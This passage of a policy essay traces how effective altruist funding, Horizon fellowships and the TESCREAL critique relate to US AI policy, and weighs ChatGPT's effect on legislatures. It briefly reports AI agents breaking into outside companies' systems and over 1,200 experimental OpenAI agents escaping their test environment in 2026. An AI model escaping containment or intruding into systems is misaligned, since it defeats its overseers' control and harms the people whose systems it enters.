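Offices have an obvious motive to play down the role of outsiders, but Young's answer is still a reason not to count every placement as influence over AI law. Blumenthal's case suggests influence more strongly, because the fellow's former employer, the funder's allies and the senator all favoured some form of licensing. But without knowing what the fellow did, nobody can tell whether the senator needed persuading.

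Bordelon's clearest evidence of an attempt to change the law is an email from Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House. On 19 April 2023 Alstott sent a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay's founder had set up. He wrote that he had already shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted the plan kept private because it was unfinished.

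This is the kind of ready proposal that Kingdon's theory requires, and it was circulating four weeks before Altman mentioned licences to the Senate. It also shows that someone in the safety network was pressing for a particular law, despite Open Philanthropy's earlier hesitation about doing so. Bordelon noted that RAND received its $5.5 million AI grant in the same month. The timing does not prove that the grant paid for the plan, since Alstott may well have started writing before the money came. Congress did not pass the plan.

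### Whether Horizon chose believers

The press account would be stronger if Horizon had selected people who already feared an AI catastrophe and sent them to useful offices. Zwetsloot denied both, telling Politico that the fellowship had no policy goals, included people with many different views and did not direct anyone to a particular office. Levine added that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even when Horizon's founders were still consultants for Open Philanthropy.

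Bordelon then found a Google document that Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022. The people it invited to apply included those who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks" and the long-term effects of technology. It also said that ideological diversity was valuable and that candidates did not need to hold a particular worldview. The sentence about catastrophic risks was gone from Horizon's own page by the time Bordelon was writing.

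The document makes the denials less complete, because in 2022 the funder publicly described whom the programme wanted and included its own concerns in the description. People who shared those concerns were more likely to apply, so the fellowship could have ended up with many of them even if the selectors never asked about anyone's beliefs. The document does not prove that anyone rejected sceptics, and a person can be interested in a risk without believing it is likely.

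Politico also failed to learn how much Horizon still depended on its first patron. Levine would not give a total, and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked about the share. Tax records have since provided part of the answer. Grantable's profile based on them, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, lists $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of that, or 39 percent.

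Another 58 percent came through three organisations that manage donor-advised funds. A donor puts money into such a fund and later recommends a charity, and the tax filing lists the managing organisation as the giver. The records therefore cannot show whether Horizon had found many independent supporters or was receiving more money from the same circle of donors. Skaggs's complaint about disclosure applies more clearly to this money than to the original $3 million, which Open Philanthropy had acknowledged.

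Supporters and critics agreed that offices accepted the fellows because Congress had very few staff members who understood the technology. Zwetsloot said that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them, and that he looked forward to programmes like his becoming unnecessary. Without Horizon, Heinrich's office might have had no AI specialist, a fellow from another programme or more help from company lobbyists, and Bordelon's critics would not have welcomed all of these equally.

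The critics had little to offer the same offices. In late September 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and other groups held a Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that this loose alliance could not match the other side's money and organisation.

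### Politico's later reports

Bordelon complicated his own story in December 2023, when he reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon 2023) that large technology companies were also helping to pay for AI staff in Congress through a science nonprofit, the AAAS. It was one of the organisations Zwetsloot and Levine had named in Horizon's defence. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supported its group of six AI fellows.

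This strengthened the general complaint about outside money but weakened the specific complaint about Open Philanthropy, because OpenAI could contribute to a fellowship itself and did not need Moskovitz's foundation to get help to Congress. Anyone tracing the effect of Horizon's fellows now also had to separate it from that of industry-funded fellows working on the same bills.

A second article that winter, *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (2023), was harsher. Its sources described group houses, polyamory and a "cult", and one biosecurity researcher called the movement's arrival "an epic infiltration". The researcher asked for anonymity for fear of losing the favour of funders with ties to effective altruism. That fear is a sign of how much the funders mattered in biosecurity, but the anonymity means readers cannot judge what the researcher knew or wanted.

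The article gives a more useful account of how money might change research without anyone giving an order. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, had worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which receives money from Open Philanthropy. She said her superiors repeatedly pressed staff to concentrate on global catastrophes to secure future grants. The center replied that it had worked on large biological threats long before its first Open Philanthropy grant, in 2016, and that it did not work on existential risks. Both statements can be true, since an institute can have a long-standing interest and still emphasise the part a funder prefers.

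Some of the article's evidence also counts against a takeover. A campaigner from the Future of Life Institute urged Representative Ted Lieu to restrict the free release of AI models, but Lieu would not commit. He wondered why the same groups rarely asked him to regulate facial recognition. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, had heard that the newcomers were struggling to persuade people because their demands were so sweeping. The article's most specific claim of success, that RAND had a crucial role in drafting Biden's executive order, concerns a think tank rather than the fellows in Congress.

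Samuel Hammond, an economist allied with the movement, thought effective altruists deserved credit for starting to build a policy network nearly ten years earlier, when hardly anyone else was thinking about the subject. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said people had also dismissed the organization's work on pandemics as speculative before Covid. He acknowledged that experts disagreed about existential risk from AI, but said that was a reason to weigh the arguments. Hammond and the anonymous researcher both described the network's early start but disagreed about whether its cause was a good one.

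By the spring of 2024, Politico was reporting that a rival lobbying effort led by IBM and Meta was winning, so any control the safety network had over Washington the previous October had not lasted long. Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House task force on AI, called licensing "the wrong path".

### How the right took up the story

Conservative outlets could use Politico's findings almost unchanged. The Daily Caller News Foundation described Open Philanthropy as "left-wing billionaire-backed", and The New American repeated Raji's argument that licensing would protect a few large firms. At this stage, right-wing writers were mostly borrowing a complaint from researchers who wanted stricter rules for AI companies.

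By late 2025, press coverage had turned to different policies. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* focused on controls on advanced chip exports to China. Horizon's own profiles mentioned one fellow who had supported such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who had researched them at the Commerce Department office that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government.

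The Examiner noted that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow before introducing the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers give American customers priority over foreign ones. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Many national security conservatives want to keep advanced chips from China for their own reasons, so Banks may have needed no encouragement. The Examiner counted nine placements with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, which fits badly with the idea of a left-wing operation. A source close to Horizon said that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism and export controls, and the Examiner confirmed that some had published essays against the movement's apocalyptic arguments.

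Supporters and critics of the fellowship cite the same outcome. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable evaluation for donors, reports that everyone who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. To a donor, this is a sign of value for money, but the Examiner saw the job offers as a way for Horizon's influence to outlast its payments.

Other articles extended the chain beyond government. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* gives the example of The Argument, a centre-left outlet that received $1 million from Open Philanthropy and then ran several pieces critical of AI companies. The grant's stated purpose was journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth. In May 2026, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* asked whether Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump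 supporter who was campaigning for careful regulation of AI, might be the "witting or unwitting" face of a movement that effective altruists had started. The suggestion that she was unwitting would be hard for her to disprove.

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, made the broadest claim in November 2025, when he argued that Americans distrusted AI because donors had paid for propaganda. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced his argument to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk. Weiss-Blatt estimated that a few donors, including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, had together spent more than $1 billion on the issue.

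To show that the money had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of donations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, had a better objection. He told Roytburg that people mostly worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs. A successful campaign about extinction should have made people more afraid of extinction.

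### The White House campaign of September 2026

In September 2026 the argument became part of the Trump administration's public message. After several AI company leaders called for slower development, Trump responded that fears of an AI takeover were a hoax. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the department's under secretary, called the movement's ideology "pretty dystopian". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) found that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy in a wider online campaign for AI.

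A memo then began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported that its author was a political adviser to Trump who worked outside the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and called the Amodeis' connections, including Daniela Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky, "The Anthropic knot." Bordelon had reported the marriage three years earlier. Karnofsky now also works at Anthropic, according to eNCA.

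Anthropic's leaders say they do not belong to the movement, and the memo's author did not directly connect Dario Amodei to its list of ideas likely to offend conservatives, such as rights for digital minds. Blaming one company's friends for the warnings also leaves out other AI leaders. Curi and Caputo noted that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had called for a slowdown too, after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems.

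Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, saw the attacks as a way to discredit anxiety about AI before it turned into legislation. If so, they had not yet worked, since 63 percent of Americans in a Politico poll said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The poll also weakens Adelstein's reply to Sacks, because fear of extinction had by then become common. But it followed a summer of real security incidents and warnings from company leaders, so it does not show that donors caused this fear.

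The Bull Moose Project reported that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and had another $37.8 billion in pledges, and the New York Post publicised the report. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the Post's account deceptive. The quoted figures are themselves a reason for caution, since only about $611 million of the total went to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that for years global health and development had received much more of the movement's money than AI had.

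In October the Stanford Review, a conservative student paper, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), which tried to reconstruct an entire campaign. Its account began with the disclosure on 21 July that more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment. Two days later Lieu introduced a bill to require a kill switch for AI systems, and within the week 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter calling for a slowdown. Two groups had helped with the letter, and Wang linked them to effective altruism through their donors, their leaders' former jobs and one leader's account on the movement's online forum. Wang also noted that Lieu had received donations from Anthropic.

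Wang's method resembles Bordelon's, but the links are weaker. A forum account shows what somebody reads, and people who share an employer or a donor may never have planned anything together. Lieu resisted the safety campaigners in 2023 and was still asking for evidence of a specific threat in 2024. When he introduced his bill, he cited the escape, which was the sort of evidence he had been asking for. The two-day turnaround suggests that somebody already had a draft, but a list of campaign donations cannot show who wrote it.

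### Opposite complaints about one network

The critics of 2023 thought the safety network was helping AI companies escape regulation by drawing Congress's attention to rogue superintelligence and away from bias, privacy and copyright, where rules would cost the companies money immediately. Writers on the left still connect the effective altruism movement with the industry's interests. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced it to justify hoarding wealth. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, objected that the movement had grown too close to the companies to restrain them and was too willing to hand the future to AI.

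Sacks and other officials make nearly the reverse complaint. They think the network is imposing regulation that would slow American companies and let China win. They also suspect it of working for one of those companies. In September, Crozier (2026) made this connection in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

These complaints can overlap, since a licensing law could burden the whole industry and still help the firms best able to comply. Raji feared this, and the right now says roughly the same about Anthropic. But the network cannot have both kept Congress from regulating AI companies and burdened them with heavy regulation, unless critics are talking about different rules or different years. The grants and friendships that both sides cite are consistent with either story, so deciding between them would require looking at the particular measures and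 who paid to comply with them.

OpenAI's place in the story has changed most. In 2023 Bordelon's sources named it among the companies likely to benefit from the network's proposals. By 2025 its president, Greg Brockman, was helping to finance Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* described as leading the industry's campaign against AI laws. Nathan Leamer, who runs Leading the Future's affiliate Build American AI, oversaw a $10 million advertising campaign to override state AI laws, according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*. The New York Post's article on the Bull Moose report quoted Leamer complaining about the "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism".

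## The TESCREAL critique: an ideology behind the policy

Grants and job placements help explain how people who feared an AI catastrophe got close to lawmakers. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, trace the fear itself to a family of beliefs about remaking humanity. Torres had held many of those beliefs for about ten years. The pair introduced the acronym TESCREAL for the beliefs in 2023 and published their full argument, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in the journal First Monday in April 2024.

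Their critique adds to the capture account a form of influence that Politico's reporting lacked. If a worldview shapes policy, an adviser can bring it into a senator's office without taking a donor's money or following anyone's instructions.

### Seven ideologies

The acronym began as a convenience. At a 2023 event, Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that the two of them kept having to list several movements after each person's name. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, had ties to nearly all of them. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated guide to the paper, describes the seven roughly as follows:

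- Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind.
- Extropians, who organised in the late 1980s, were libertarian transhumanists who hoped for unlimited growth in intelligence and lifespan.
- Singularitarians expect AI to start improving itself and quickly surpass humanity.
- Cosmists, in the modern sense, want our successors to spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
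- Rationalists belong to a community that grew up around LessWrong, a blog founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and try to reason more accurately.
- Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with the resources they have.
- Longtermists think that our effects on the far future matter more than almost anything happening today.

### From eugenics to "safety"

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, explains that Gebru and Torres begin by dividing the history of eugenics into two waves. In the first, followers of the Victorian scientist Francis Galton wanted to improve the population over generations by controlling who had children. In the second, from the 1990s, supporters hoped that genetic engineering and other new technology could improve people within a single generation. The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two waves.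 He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

Gebru and Torres also argue that the old prejudices survived. According to Globaia, their evidence includes messages from 1996 in which prominent Extropians ranked races by intelligence. They also cite Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who described how the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a scoring system that took points away from a candidate with an IQ of 100.

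Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a proposed system that could do almost any intellectual task, though its builders do not agree on a definition. Believers expect AGI to end ageing and let humanity spread to the stars, or to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. Longtermists quantify these hopes and fears. Bostrom estimated that the reachable universe could support 10⁵⁸ future people, most of them digital. A project that reduced the chance of extinction by one in 10⁴⁰ would then have an expected benefit of 10⁵⁸ × 10⁻⁴⁰, or 10¹⁸ lives, more than a hundred million times the number of people alive now. Torres objects that this reasoning makes the 1.3 billion people in severe poverty look unimportant.

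Gebru and Torres say that talk of existential risk lets AGI developers present themselves as guardians of humanity while avoiding responsibility for the harm they already do. One example is the treatment of Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters, some for as little as $1.32 an hour.

They propose that developers stop trying to build AGI and work instead on systems for defined tasks, such as detecting a crop disease or translating a particular language. Engineers can test a translation system because they know what it is supposed to do, but nobody can list every use of a system meant for everything. Meta advertised its Galactica model for summarising papers, solving mathematical problems and more, then withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense.

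This engineering argument, that general systems cannot be tested properly, does not depend on the history of transhumanism. But it leaves out a partial solution that governments and companies have since tried. They test general models for particular dangers, such as help with building weapons. These tests can find a specific danger but cannot establish that a model is safe for every use.

### Where the ideas came from and what people believe now

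The most common objection to the eugenics argument is that it commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by its origin. *Against TESCREALISM*, a blog essay, compares the argument to calling someone a eugenicist because a great-great-grandfather was one. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also helped develop the statistics of correlation, and people don't generally reject medical research for using those methods.

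Gebru and Torres can answer that they found the same attitudes in the movement's recent writing. But that is a claim about what people believe now, and most of their evidence comes from prominent individuals. That evidence may show that leading figures tolerated ugly views about intelligence, but not how common those views are among the fellows and researchers who advise governments. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI do not share these ideologies.

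James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, object to the TESCREAL critique from the left. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they accuse critics of treating very different philosophies as one plot. They discussed the acronym again on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), along with the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and alternatives to it. On their view, a socialist can want longer lives and better technology without wanting billionaires to decide who gets them. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres said there may be something to the related charge that the left lacks an equally compelling vision of the future.

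The fullest reply is Ozy Brennan's essay *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan finds the concept useful for explaining what people in Silicon Valley take for granted. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen disagree about almost everything to do with AI, but both assume that it will help determine humanity's future and that our descendants should settle space. Republicans and Democrats similarly agree that voters should choose their leaders. Brennan thinks Torres mistakes such shared assumptions for a shared ideology.

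Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects the technology to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks people will die if AI is delayed. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argued that the TESCREAL worldview lies behind both positions. At the Truthdig event, Torres said the two camps differ mainly over how likely AGI is to destroy humanity. A legislator deciding whether to restrict AI needs to know exactly what they disagree about, even if Torres's account of their philosophy is fair. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of texts by AI executives, found that the executives also differed in how they promoted technology and responded to concerns about it.

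Gebru has a better reply to the point about safety advocates who want to stop AI. She told the Truthdig audience that the people who warn about AGI keep founding companies to build it. Elon Musk helped start OpenAI after Google bought DeepMind, and he launched xAI within months of signing the 2023 pause letter. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Such founders may benefit from rules that make it harder for others to compete. But the pattern does not fit Yudkowsky or the letter's many signatories who had no AI company to protect.

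Torres also worries that anyone who believes in a future paradise could justify violence to reach it, and points to Yudkowsky's support for a treaty that would allow military strikes to stop AI development. Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist at Oxford, told Farsight that he had never met a longtermist who condoned violence. Brennan adds that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, which governments would presumably have to enforce. Torres and Yudkowsky therefore want a similar policy for very different reasons, which suggests that a person's ideology is a poor guide to the laws they will support.

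Brennan's strongest point is that concern about AI does not require Bostrom's huge numbers. Most people who worry about AI expect it to become very powerful within decades. If they put the chance that it kills everyone at 5 percent, the expected loss is 400 million of the 8 billion people now alive, without counting future generations. The argument then depends mainly on whether 5 percent is reasonable, which the history of transhumanism cannot settle. By 2025, critics had done more to explain the belief than to refute it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that developed a rigorous case against the risk.

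### What the critique says about government

Gebru and Torres say much less about governments than about companies, and their abstract does not mention governments. In Jaiswal's summary, the paper's discussion of influence covers the technology industry and billionaires who gave tens of billions of dollars to TESCREAL causes. The donations and investments listed in Globaia's guide went to AI companies and safety organisations, and none went to a congressional office or a policy fellowship.

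There is good evidence that people with these beliefs helped create the leading AI companies. DeepMind's founders won Peter Thiel's investment after attending the 2010 Singularity Summit, for example, and Sam Bankman-Fried's companies put $500 million into Anthropic. Torres told Hendrix that without these ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now", but was unsure whether the paper made that claim. If Torres is right, the beliefs affected governments indirectly, because they helped bring about OpenAI and therefore ChatGPT. But even if the movement helped inspire a product that alarmed politicians, it may have had no say in how they responded.

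The critics have gone further in conversation. At the Truthdig event, Torres said longtermists were "shaping UN policy" but gave no example. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the special issue in which the paper appeared, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. Horizon's tax records make the figure plausible, though not all of its fellows work in Congress. Metcalf's argument is again about money, and the press had already made it.

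### How the field recruits and persuades

A study in the same issue of First Monday looks more closely at how these ideas spread. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They examine four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

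These activities reinforce one another. The study opens with a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about AI's future. The student chooses a career meant to reduce the risks, takes a job at a company that builds language models and spends evenings reading research posted on the forums. Eventually the student notices that the same community is influencing how companies, journalists and policymakers think about AI. The community has affected the student's reading, career and sense of which problems are serious, without anyone ordering the student to do anything.

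Money made the field grow faster. Shazeda Ahmed, the lead author, told Hendrix that the team began the study in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's Future Fund was giving large sums to the field. Some of the fund's grants freed computer science professors from teaching for a semester so they could do research. Ahmed said recipients saw this as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. She also kept meeting people wearing effective altruism merchandise who said they liked the community but did not agree with all the ideas. Both examples suggest that people can help a movement grow without fully sharing its beliefs.

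The field's separation from universities may have strengthened its common culture. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from some of academia's problems but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths. One strength they may have lost is criticism from people who do not already accept the field's assumptions.

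Ahmed's group wrote that public discussion of existential risk had led policymakers in Europe and North America to turn to the AI safety community for solutions. But they studied how that community develops and maintains itself, not how officials reached decisions. They also deliberately left out other communities, such as AI ethics, which has its own conferences, funders and career paths. A comparison could have shown whether AI safety recruits in an unusual way or just has more money.

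Metcalf and Jenna Burrell, who edited First Monday's special issue, told Hendrix that they had gathered papers on power in AI that were struggling to find a publisher, and that the contributors reviewed one another's work. Earlier reviewers had complained that some papers generalised too much about people, which the editors saw as pressure not to criticise the field. The editors may have been right about the pressure, but Brennan's main objection to TESCREAL is also that it generalises too much.

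### Influence without instructions

Ahmed's study helps explain how a shared culture could affect a law without anyone directing it. An official writing rules for advanced AI looks for people who know the subject. Many of them learned it from the same books, forums and courses, so they tend to name the same dangers and recommend the same tests. The official mistakes this for independent agreement and writes those dangers into the rules. Each adviser is sincere, and there may be no payments behind the advice.

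Value judgements can enter policy in the same way. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential risk research, argues that the field's most influential approach builds moral values into its analysis. If advisers define the worst outcome as the loss of humanity's long-term potential, a harm to one group will rank low however carefully they measure it.

Biden's executive order shows both the appeal of this explanation and its limits. The order's examples of serious risks were weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI evading human control. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) points out that AI companies' safety frameworks now concentrate on almost the same dangers. Most of those frameworks, with exceptions including Nvidia's and Cohere's, have no threshold at which racial discrimination would require the company to act.

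A shared culture could have produced this similarity, but governments worried about weapons and cyberattacks long before LessWrong existed, and security officials didn't need a philosophy of the far future to list them as risks. The danger of AI evading human control is more distinctive of the safety community, which had spent years developing the idea. Four of the order's eight principles concerned workers, consumers, privacy and civil rights, which suggests that advisers from other traditions also had influence.

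Policymakers in Washington shared other beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix that they resist criticism of technology because they connect technological progress with American dominance, and that companies encourage this view. That view favours building AI quickly, which is the opposite of what many safety advocates want.

Advisers sometimes agree for good reason. Public health officials in different countries recommend similar measures against cholera because they all learned that germs cause it. Their shared training helps because the theory is correct and outsiders have tested it thoroughly. The evidence on AI catastrophe was much less settled in 2023, so officials had more reason to seek advice from people with different training.

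Influence through beliefs also requires different remedies from influence through money. Disclosing who pays a Senate fellow would help with the conflicts of interest that Politico's sources described, but not with an unpaid adviser who had absorbed the same ideas at university. A wider choice of experts would protect better against that. But Brennan is right that all social movements, including the critics' own, recruit supporters, raise money and talk to governments. The remaining complaint is about unequal resources, and it would apply even if every longtermist belief were true.

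### The critique in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the history of eugenics or on claims about the founders' philosophy. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argued that discussion of AGI was supposed to unite AI researchers around a common goal but had instead drawn the field into controversy.

Other writers have cited the critique as though it had established the effect on policy. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites Ahmed's group to support the claim that an epistemic culture drives much of today's policymaking. The group's study is good evidence that the culture exists, but much weaker evidence that it drives policy.

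Silva's November 2026 study combines both First Monday papers with new data. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5 percent of the papers to 6.4 percent and overtook ethics research. Only 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

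The study's categories explain some of this contrast. Each paper was assigned to only one category, and Silva defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, including discrimination. A paper on racial bias would therefore usually count as ethics, even if its author considered it a safety problem. Silva acknowledges that the definitions were the study's main design choice, and would reply that leaving race out of "safety" is the problem. The growth of safety research is harder to attribute to the categories, although much of it came after ChatGPT's release, when companies and governments had new reasons to study the risks.

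Silva also writes that AI safety has shifted political attention away from present harms through money and political influence. The conference papers are not evidence for or against that claim, because they show what researchers studied, not what legislators discussed.

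## The third account: ChatGPT, not earlier advocacy, moved governments

The simplest explanation of why legislators turned to AI in 2023 is the release of ChatGPT. This explanation does not require donors, fellowships or a shared philosophy. Researchers had warned about advanced AI for more than twenty years, but few politicians had read them. Then OpenAI released a chatbot that anyone could use to draft a speech or write a school essay, so nobody had to persuade legislators that AI had become powerful. The National Law Review described a member of Congress using ChatGPT to draft opening remarks for a hearing on AI. The House issued guidelines that allowed members and their staff to use it "for research and evaluation only".

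The strongest version of the ChatGPT account is that governments would have taken up AI in 2023 even if nobody had spent any money preparing them for it, and that the preparation made little difference to what they then did. The evidence is much better for the first claim, about attention, than for the second, about policy.

### A common assumption with few open defenders

Journalists and commentators usually took ChatGPT's effect on governments for granted. Appel, in *Big Tech wants AI referee but lawmakers differ on approach to regs*, wrote that the chatbot's popularity had "escalated calls globally" for controls. *AI Trending in Congress*, a commentary from the centre-right American Action Forum, treated the hearings of May 2023 as one more congressional fad. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* (2023) reported that by August the AI boom had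 made Congress move faster than usual. These writers were covering the week's news and did not compare ChatGPT with other possible causes. Among officials, Senator Hawley came closest to making an argument when he said the May hearing would have been impossible a year earlier.

Some of the clearest statements of this account come from people who had worried about AI for years. One commenter on the 2023 LessWrong post *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* wrote that before ChatGPT it had not been clear that the public and regulators would care about AI long before it matched human abilities. Another recalled that for fifteen years the average person had cared far more about the economy and health care than about AI, with no sign that this would change so suddenly.

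Few people openly argue that ChatGPT, rather than earlier advocacy, moved governments. Readers more often get that impression from histories that begin with ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

### Legislatures and news sites before and after

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) counts what legislatures do about AI each year. The witness figures below come from its *AI Index Report 2026*, and the other figures come from its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*.

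| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in the legislatures of 80 countries | 1,247 | 2,175 |
| AI-related bills proposed in the US Congress | 88 | 181 |
| AI-related bills proposed in US states | 61 | 150 |
| Witnesses at AI-related hearings in the US Congress | 18 | 131 |
| AI-related laws passed in 128 countries | 39 | 28 |

The researchers counted mentions by searching the minutes of legislative sessions for the words "artificial intelligence", so the count could include passing remarks as well as long debates. Mentions had risen almost tenfold since 2016, which puts the 2016 total at around 220 to 240. Mentions had therefore already grown more than fivefold by 2022, or by about a third a year on average. At that pace, the total for 2023 would have been about 1,650. The actual total was some 500 higher, so a little more than half of that year's increase was above the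 earlier trend.

This calculation is rough, and so is the underlying count. A later summary, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, gives only 1,557 mentions in 75 countries for 2023, and 1,889 mentions for 2024. The continued rise in 2024 and the 102 witnesses who testified in 2025 do at least count against the idea of a fad.

The number of new laws fell in 2023, and only two of the 28 dealt mainly with AI. Congress passed one of its 181 bills. The fall shows that legislators can talk far more about a subject without passing more laws on it. It is not evidence that ChatGPT had no effect, because laws often take years to write.

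Stanford HAI thought the extra bills in Congress "likely" reflected growing public awareness of tools such as ChatGPT. A later edition of its report describes the rise in witnesses as consistent with the arrival of generative AI, which produces text or images. Neither edition tests this explanation. Yearly totals could not separate ChatGPT's effect from the effects of GPT-4 and both open letters, which came out in 2023.

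*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examines 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. Software labelled every sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

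Multiplying the two figures gives about 50 articles a month that mentioned danger before ChatGPT and about 377 afterwards. Most of this increase came from growth in the total number of articles, since the proportion mentioning danger changed much less.

Two of the researchers also read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from sentences about fraud, abuse and exam cheating. Sentences about very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to nearly 30 percent of the sample. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused these changes. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones.

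### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the two letters

The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came within six months, and any of them could have drawn governments' attention to AI. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eight days before the pause letter. Anything governments and newspapers did about AI before 14 March must therefore have been a response to ChatGPT or to something older.

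On 8 March, a panel of experts urged the House Oversight Committee to regulate AI. One of them, Aleksander Mądry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that easy-to-use tools such as ChatGPT had made the technology more popular and sped up its development, according to Courthouse News' *AI experts warn against abdicating regulation to Big Tech*. Another witness, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told Congress to hear from people falsely identified by facial recognition or denied credit and jobs by biased algorithms. Those harms were familiar before ChatGPT, but the chatbot had given Hickok a larger audience for them.

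Both sides of the dispute about extinction that followed the pause letter had also appeared in newspapers a month before it, at least in Sweden. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites an opinion piece of 18 February 2023 in Göteborgs-Posten that accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later the same newspaper published an article whose title means roughly "Scare stories about AI hide the real problems". Moa Johansson, one of the article's writers, later helped write the study.

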